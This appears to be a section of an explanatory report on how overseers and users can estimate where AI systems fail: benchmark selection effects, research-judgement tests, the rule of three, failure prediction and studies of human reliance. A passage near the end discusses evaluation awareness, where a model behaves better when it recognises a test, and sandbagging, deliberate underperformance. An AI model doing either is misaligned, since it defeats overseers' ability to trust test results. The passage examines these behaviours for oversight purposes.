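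### Questions chosen because models had failed them

The Google researchers began with mistakes people had shared on social media after new models came out. They sorted these into 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, people could solve it without special knowledge, and failing it would look absurd for such a capable model.

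Because of this filter, the 3% error rate probably overstates how often the best models fail on easy questions in general. The filter was fairly weak, however. Five models tried each question four times, and over 20 attempts, a question that every model gets wrong 1% of the time still has an 18% chance of getting in. Some questions are probably in the exam because one model got them wrong once.

A stricter filter can produce very low scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level knowledge, excluded any question that an AI model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). GPT-4o then scored 2.7%, which reflects the filter as well as the model's ability. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also removed questions that were too easy for models, but does not specify which models it used to identify them.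 If the results include some of those models, the filter may have lowered their scores more than other models'.

Google's exam requires failures to look absurd, which also limits what an overseer can learn from it. It excludes plausible errors, such as an invented detail in a good summary, which are harder to notice.

### What the errors in visual perception show

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. How much worse the models were at visual questions depends on what share of the questions were visual. Their error rate on visual questions was 2.7 times their rate on the others if half the questions were visual, and about eight times if a quarter were.

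This result suggests that an overseer check answers that depend on an image before answers that depend only on text. Letting the model reason for longer is a less promising remedy for errors about images, because Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A person, or a separate program that measures the image, may have to check these answers.

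"Visual perception" is still a broad category. At an error rate of 3%, a model gets about 16 of the 544 questions wrong on one pass. If 73% of those errors are visual, about 12 are spread over skills such as counting and naming colours. The overseer learns that images are risky but not which images, and most of the answers they check will be right.

### Judging research proposals

Many of the judgements that overseers care about have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones, using researchers' opinions as the standard. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

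The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores, and that researcher's preference counts as the right answer. One person supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. Baig and colleagues compared the preferences with other researchers' scores, which agreed 77% of the time. The 77% therefore measures agreement among researchers, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

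The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. To judge these figures, an overseer needs to know how far a model's score can stray from 50% by luck. For a model that guesses on 92 independent pairs, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model is at the edge of what guessing could produce.

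Testing many models makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual scores had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Claude Fable 5 may still have some skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It also did slightly better (64%) on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the official preference.

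The pairs are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they involve only 50 proposals. Four of these proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of the four could get up to ten pairs wrong and lose up to 11 percentage points. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than 5 points.

An overseer doesn't need to know any right answers to detect that these models are sensitive to the order of the options. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that a model gave to its preferred one changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes tended to score worse on the test, even though the researchers had averaged over both orders.

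*TASTE* does not show that models lack research judgement in general. A reader of its announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had written little reasoning and could not search the web. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research judgement. Models designed a series of experiments on each of eight problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and scores were based on measured results instead of researchers' opinions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempts with less than half the computing.

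### Whether to invert a model that scores below chance

Sarah Wang repeated the proposal test in November 2026 and found that two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. An overseer might be tempted to pick whichever proposal that model rejects.

The case for doing so depends on how far below 50% the score is. With 92 pairs, a score of 45% is only one standard error below chance, and a guesser would score that low or lower about one time in six. Guessing becomes an unlikely explanation only when the score is about 39% or lower. Even then, the overseer should allow for having picked the lowest of several models' scores.

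Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41%, or about 38 pairs out of 92. A guesser would do that badly only about 6% of the time, but at least one of 19 independent guessers would do so about two thirds of the time. The models' scores varied no more than luck would explain, so an overseer using the Beta-Bernoulli rule should start close to their average of 52% and give that prior a large weight. With a weight of 500, the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is (260 + 38) / 592, or 50.3%, which also gives the overseer no reason to invert its answers.

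When Baig and colleagues removed every pair that contained one of the four most frequent proposals, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched only 27% of the researchers' preferences on the remaining 52 pairs. Random guessing would score that low less than once in a thousand tests, so luck is a poor explanation, even for the lowest score among 19 models. On the 40 removed pairs, Gemini must have matched about 60% of the preferences. The 19 models averaged 44% on the 52 pairs, which suggests that many of them share a preference that the researchers do not.

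Identifying that preference would be more useful than inverting the answers. One known candidate is a tendency to give too much credit to proposals that answer the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. With that question hidden, models did 17 percentage points better on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. An overseer who had been inverting the models' answers would have had to stop once the question was hidden.

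An overseer who still suspects that a model's judgements are reversed can test it on new pairs. If its true accuracy is 41%, a test on about 240 independent pairs would have an 80% chance of showing accuracy clearly below 50%. Its inverted answers would be right 59% of the time, still well below the 77% agreement among researchers.

### What a test without failures can show

Sometimes a model passes every test. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often it could still fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

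*p* = 3/*n*

With 95% confidence, then, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and 1,000 tests put it below about 0.3%.

The limit holds only if the tests are drawn in the same way as the cases the model will handle in use. It applies to the average failure rate over all those cases, so the rate on a rare kind of case can be much higher. If a kind of case makes up a share *s* of the total, the overall failure rate is at least *s* times the rate on that kind. The rate on that kind can therefore be as high as 3/(*n* × *s*), up to a maximum of 100%. The table shows how high it can be after 1,000 tests without a failure.

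| Share of all cases | Expected number in 1,000 tests | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 30% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 100% |

A model that reviews payments might always approve a certain kind of fraud, which makes up one payment in 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen payments has a 90% chance of containing none of these frauds, so the model will probably pass. The 0.3% limit on the failure rate is correct, since the true rate is only 0.01%. But a bank that handles a million payments a year will approve about 100 of these frauds. If criminals discover the weakness and the fraud grows to 5% of payments, the failure rate will be about 17 times the limit, because the payments no longer resemble the ones in the test.

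To show that the model misses fewer than 10% of such frauds, the bank would need to test it on about 30 of them and find no misses. It would have to sample around 300,000 payments at random to find that many, so it would do better to collect or construct the examples deliberately. But it can do this only for kinds of fraud that somebody has thought of.

Variants and repeated tries should not count as separate tests in this calculation. If 300 tests consist of 75 families of four, and a model that passes one question in a family usually passes the rest, the safe limit is 3/75, or 4%, instead of 1%. A developer can also make the limit meaningless by training the model until it passes a fixed set of tests, because the model may have learned to pass those tests without improving on the cases they were meant to represent.

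### Predicting failures on new questions

An overseer can also use past test results to estimate which new answers are most likely to be wrong. The usual approach is to describe each tested question by features such as subject, length and format, fit a statistical model that predicts failure from those features, and apply the model to new questions.

Even mediocre predictions can make checking more efficient. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and an overseer has time to check 100. The overseer has risk estimates for all the answers, with a discrimination of 0.71, like ChatGPT's forecasts about open geometry problems. Checking at random would find about five errors. Checking the 100 riskiest answers would find about 14, if the estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

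The other 36 errors would remain, and some might be of a kind the statistical model has no data on. It would then base its estimate on the tested questions that look most similar, which is risky because small differences can matter. In Google's exam, an AI model could pass one question and fail another that differed only in wording or layout. The choice of features also matters, because the questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for AI models.

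*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and recommended that designers map both what can and what can't be measured, and develop better measures of probability. An overseer could then treat a low risk estimate based on 500 similar tests differently from one based on none.

People can also search directly for unknown kinds of failure. Alongside its exam, Google opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Such a contest can show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is, because entrants look for failures instead of sampling ordinary cases. Once someone finds a new kind of error, an overseer can collect examples of it and measure the failure rate.

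### When a model recognises a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than usual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. It warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* is more sceptical, and argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

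Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests of whether it stays within its instructions, but it recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 100 tests show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises 99%, only ten informative tests remain, and a failure rate of up to 26% would be compatible with the results. (The rule of three gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few tests.) The tests in the fraud example missed a rare kind of case, but these tests mostly miss cases the model thinks are real, which make up nearly all real use.

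The overseer can't tell exactly how many tests the model recognised, because its written reasoning may mention only some of them. An overseer can run the same task in a realistic version and an obviously artificial one and compare the results. A difference would show that the model responds to signs of testing. No difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

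Evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for tests of ability, because recognising an exam does not help a model count coffee mugs. But a model could do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the things that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about. A score slightly below 50% on research proposals is much easier to explain by luck or a difference in taste than by sandbagging. A model would have to recognise the researchers' preferences to avoid them reliably, but if it always chose the opposite, it would score close to zero. It could also hide its ability by guessing, which would not reliably put its score below chance.

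## What a user must know to rely correctly, and attempts to teach it

What a user should do with an answer depends not only on how often the system is right on that kind of question, but also on how well the user would do alone, how much harm a wrong answer would cause and how hard the answer is to check.

### A rule for relying and checking

For one kind of case, let *p* be the system's accuracy, *u* the user's accuracy when working alone, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a check that always finds the right answer. The user can choose between:

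- accepting the system's answer, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*
- using their own answer, with an expected loss of (1 − *u*)*L*
- checking, at a cost of *c*

The smallest of these is best. The user should therefore prefer the system's answer to their own if *p* is greater than *u*, and check it if (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, that is, if the system's accuracy is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a check finds only a share *d* of errors, it is worthwhile when *d*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*.

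Suppose each wrong answer to the 1,000 questions from the first section costs £10, each check costs £1.50, and a user working alone is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Accept | Own answer | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (98% right) | £0.20 | £3.00 | £1.50 | Accept |
| Unusual (20% right) | £8.00 | £3.00 | £1.50 | Check |
| All, using the average (90.2% right) | £0.98 | £3.00 | £1.50 | Accept |

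A user who follows the rule accepts the 900 ordinary answers and checks the 100 unusual ones, for a total expected loss of £330. A user who applies the average to every question accepts everything, for an expected loss of £980. If a check cost only 50p, the second user would check everything and spend £500, although accepting the ordinary answers and checking the rest would reduce the expected loss to £230. People who rely on the average therefore check too few unusual answers when checks are expensive and too many ordinary ones when checks are cheap.

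The rule assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's answer can also be partly right or a matter of opinion. A user can apply the rule to each claim in a long answer, but then needs to know how accurate the system is on each kind of claim.

### When the user can't tell the kinds apart

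If the user can't recognise unusual questions, the average is the right figure, and accepting everything is the best policy. Sorting the questions perfectly would be worth £650, the difference between £980 and £330.

Even rough sorting helps. Suppose the user flags 70 of the 100 unusual questions, but also flags 90 ordinary ones by mistake. Checking all 160 costs £240, and the answers they don't check contain about 40 errors, which cost £402, for a total of £642. Checking the flagged questions saves money as long as more than one in six of them is unusual, because the system's accuracy on them is then below 85%. To gain from inverting the flagged answers instead, the user would have to sort much more accurately.

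Users may also misjudge their own accuracy. Someone should follow a system that has a 60% chance of being right if their own chance is 50%, but not if it is 80%. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated both chances for each case in a task where people predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. To estimate a participant's chance, they built simple rules from the participant's earlier decisions, let the participant correct them, and applied them to similar cases with known answers. In an experiment with 293 people, three ways of using these estimates led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. The method depends on a model of each user's judgement, which few users have.

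### Lessons about where a system fails

The simplest way to teach people where a system is reliable and where it fails is to tell them. This can save them from having to work it out themselves, which many people find difficult. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier experiment in which participants wrote their own descriptions of where a simulated AI did well or badly. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the participants who wrote accurate ones performed better.

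Mozannar and colleagues therefore automated the descriptions. Their program compares people's past decisions to use or ignore an AI with what would have worked best, and looks for groups of similar cases in which people chose badly. A language model then describes each group. The program searches for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside it that don't, and the language model uses them to revise the description. For example, the first description of one group of road pictures mentioned highways at night. After the program found a similar picture of a busy city street, the language model added that the roads in the group were empty.

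In the lessons, participants judged an example from each group of examples and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw a description of the group, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and advice to use or ignore the AI. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred pictures with an image-recognition system, and the other was to answer exam questions with GPT-3.5. In the traffic-light task, each group of participants had about 50 people.

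| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved people's accuracy with traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042, adjusted for multiple comparisons). The evidence that the descriptions caused this improvement is weaker. A group that practised on examples with feedback but received no descriptions scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between that group and the one with full lessons has a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

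The lessons made no difference to the exam scores. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed doubt already, and because the AI was much better than the participants. Under the decision rule, if someone can answer only 53% of the questions alone and can't look anything up, learning that the AI is weak in a subject helps only if its accuracy there is below their own.

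In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested notes that gave an AI's accuracy on particular types of item, shown next to the items they applied to. They asked 225 people to identify fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some saw both the answers and the notes. The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 items without notes and three of the ten with notes.

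On the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any task than that of people who had the AI without the notes. The notes helped most with pictures of two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these pictures than people working alone, and the notes prevented this.

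In the review task, every review was either genuine or fake, and according to the notes the AI was right only 20% of the time on some of them. This also gave people a reason to reverse the AI's answers on those reviews. But the researchers detected no improvement in accuracy on these reviews among participants with notes, compared with the other groups. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

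### Teaching the errors of language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why lessons had failed with GPT-3.5. They used two measures to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

- coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors
- error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

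In the 1,000 questions, "unusual" covers 80 of the 98 errors, or 82%, and has an error ratio of 80/20, or 4. Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three, but they note that the threshold should depend on the stakes. In the example above, where checking is worthwhile below 85% accuracy, a ratio of about 0.18 would be enough.

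They found patterns worth teaching, so a lack of patterns can't explain the earlier failure. But there was less to teach about the better model, GPT-4o. In a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%.

The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns. One method gave a language model the wrong answers and asked what they had in common. It came close for some models, but the method from Mozannar and colleagues did not. Participants in the exam experiment may therefore have received poor descriptions. However, Mozannar and colleagues had also given their program the subject of each question, which should have made the patterns easier to find.

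In a final user study, lessons helped people predict when a language model would fail but didn't make people working with the model more accurate. Both results can hold because a person may correctly expect a wrong answer without being able to work out the right one. The prediction is still useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

### Disclosing an adviser's accuracy

A developer who can't describe where a system fails can at least publish how often it is right. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of doing so, using transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. The 545 participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses, which came from GPT-4, and could keep their own or switch. The AI was right on one, two or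 three of the five. Half the participants learned how many it got right before deciding.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, not told | Switched, told | Change in accuracy, not told | Change in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Telling participants the accuracy therefore changed little for the best version but reduced reliance on the other two. With the worst version, it prevented the fall of 5 points, which was statistically significant.

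The evidence that people end up more accurate is weaker. With the worst version, final accuracy was 26% for those who weren't told and 25% for those who were. Those who weren't told had started about 6 points higher, apparently by chance, so they had more right guesses to lose.

Participants also couldn't make full use of the disclosed figure, because anyone whose guess matched the AI's couldn't change it. If an AI is right only 20% of the time, each of the two contestants it doesn't name has a 40% chance of being the right one, on average. Choosing between those two at random would have beaten the participants' own guesses, which were right 28% of the time on these transcripts.

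A single accuracy figure helps most when a system is worse than people expect everywhere, but it doesn't help them find systematic errors.

### Explanations and biased medical advice

If nobody has described a system's errors, an explanation of each answer might let users notice them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from ordinary AI models for three patients and from deliberately biased models for three others. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by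 biased AI, despite explanations*.

About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from their baseline of 73.0%.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have offset less than two thirds of the harm.

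Some heatmaps highlighted features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as low bone density in older patients. To benefit from these heatmaps, a clinician had to recognise that the feature was irrelevant and work out which predictions it would distort. Clinicians could have learned where the model erred directly from a note that it overestimated pneumonia in patients over 80, but the experiment compared only predictions with and without heatmaps.

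Later evidence also suggests that such explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The study doesn't replicate the test of biased models, because the neurosurgeons' AI was helpful overall.

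Language models give explanations in words, which are easier to follow than heatmaps but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions. Sources worked better. They give users something to check outside the model, and they made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

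An explanation can expose an error only if the reader notices the flaw in it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who noticed a mistake in a model's reasoning trusted that reasoning much less, but those who missed the mistake trusted it about as much as sound reasoning. People who agreed with the model's conclusion were also less likely to examine its reasoning, so people are least likely to catch an error they share with the model.

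People can't always tell whether an answer is right by how plausible it seems. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers say this probably reflects their choice of hard questions, so it doesn't mean that people generally prefer wrong answers.

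### General warnings and specific ones

Warning labels take less effort to provide than lessons, and legislators have proposed them for some chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, some saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI, and others saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of these warnings also mentioned the harm this can do.

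The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. But they didn't detectably change how much participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence, so they may give a false sense of protection.

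The difference between the two outcomes may be smaller than this suggests. The stronger labels lowered participants' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11. The confidence intervals for the first effect reach about 0.2, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest, so the labels may have had a small effect on both.

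A general warning also doesn't show users which answers to doubt, whereas a warning attached to a particular claim does. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a search tool based on a language model, and some versions of the tool highlighted figures according to the model's confidence. On a task where the tool gave unreliable information, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with low-confidence figures highlighted, and 58% with both high- and low-confidence figures highlighted. Yet all three groups rated the tool's reliability similarly, from 3.8 to 4.1. This remedy depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't true of every model. However, people can learn to correct for some kinds of misleading confidence.

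General lessons about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop at one school improved how students used a language model for science problems two days later. One test was whether they noticed that a suggested prompt left out information the model needed. The researchers assigned students by class timetable instead of at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study in which a short lesson did not reduce people's reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT.

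### Errors that are missing from the list

The main objection to publishing a system's known failures is that users may trust it more on everything else. Some increase in trust is justified. A user who knows that a system is right 90.2% of the time overall and learns that it gets only 20% of unusual questions right should conclude that it does better than 90.2% on the rest.

Even an incomplete list can help a user who would otherwise accept every answer. Suppose a list identifies 60 of the 100 unusual questions. The user checks those 60 answers for £90 and accepts the other 940, which contain about 50 errors that cost £500 in total. Checking and errors together cost £590, compared with £980 without a list.

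The list can do harm if it replaces the user's own suspicions. The user who flagged 160 questions, many of them wrongly, lost £642. Each unusual question on a list saves £6.50, because a £1.50 check replaces an expected loss of £8. If this user stopped flagging questions and checked only those on the list, the list would have to include at least 52 of the 100 unusual questions to keep their loss from rising. With only 30 on the list, they would lose £785. They would do better to check the listed questions and keep looking for others.

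Cabrera and colleagues report some evidence that trust rises. People who saw notes on some items relied more on the AI for items without notes, although the increase was not clearly significant compared with people who had the AI alone. Relying on it more was usually correct, because the AI was right on 95% of the items without notes. Each participant saw only one error without a note, which is too few to show whether the notes made people miss such errors.

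The traffic-light experiment fits the same pattern. Participants who took the lessons chose the AI's answer for 25.5% of pictures, compared with 16.5% for those who didn't, but this is hard to interpret because some of the lessons told them to use the AI more. The search experiment is weak evidence in the other direction. People who saw only low-confidence figures highlighted rated the tool's reliability at 3.8, slightly below the 4.1 from people who saw no highlighting. The rating might have gone up if highlighting the doubtful figures had made everything else seem safe, but a rating of the whole tool doesn't show how much people trusted the unhighlighted figures.

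Unlisted errors may matter more as models improve. The one skill that Stringham and colleagues found worth teaching for GPT-4o covered 11.2% of its errors, so a list based on it would have left out most of them. To test the objection, researchers could give a system two separate patterns of error, tell one group of participants about the first pattern and another group about neither, and compare how often each group accepts errors of the second kind. A third group could receive the same list as the first group, plus the system's error rate on everything else, to show whether including that rate avoids the problem.
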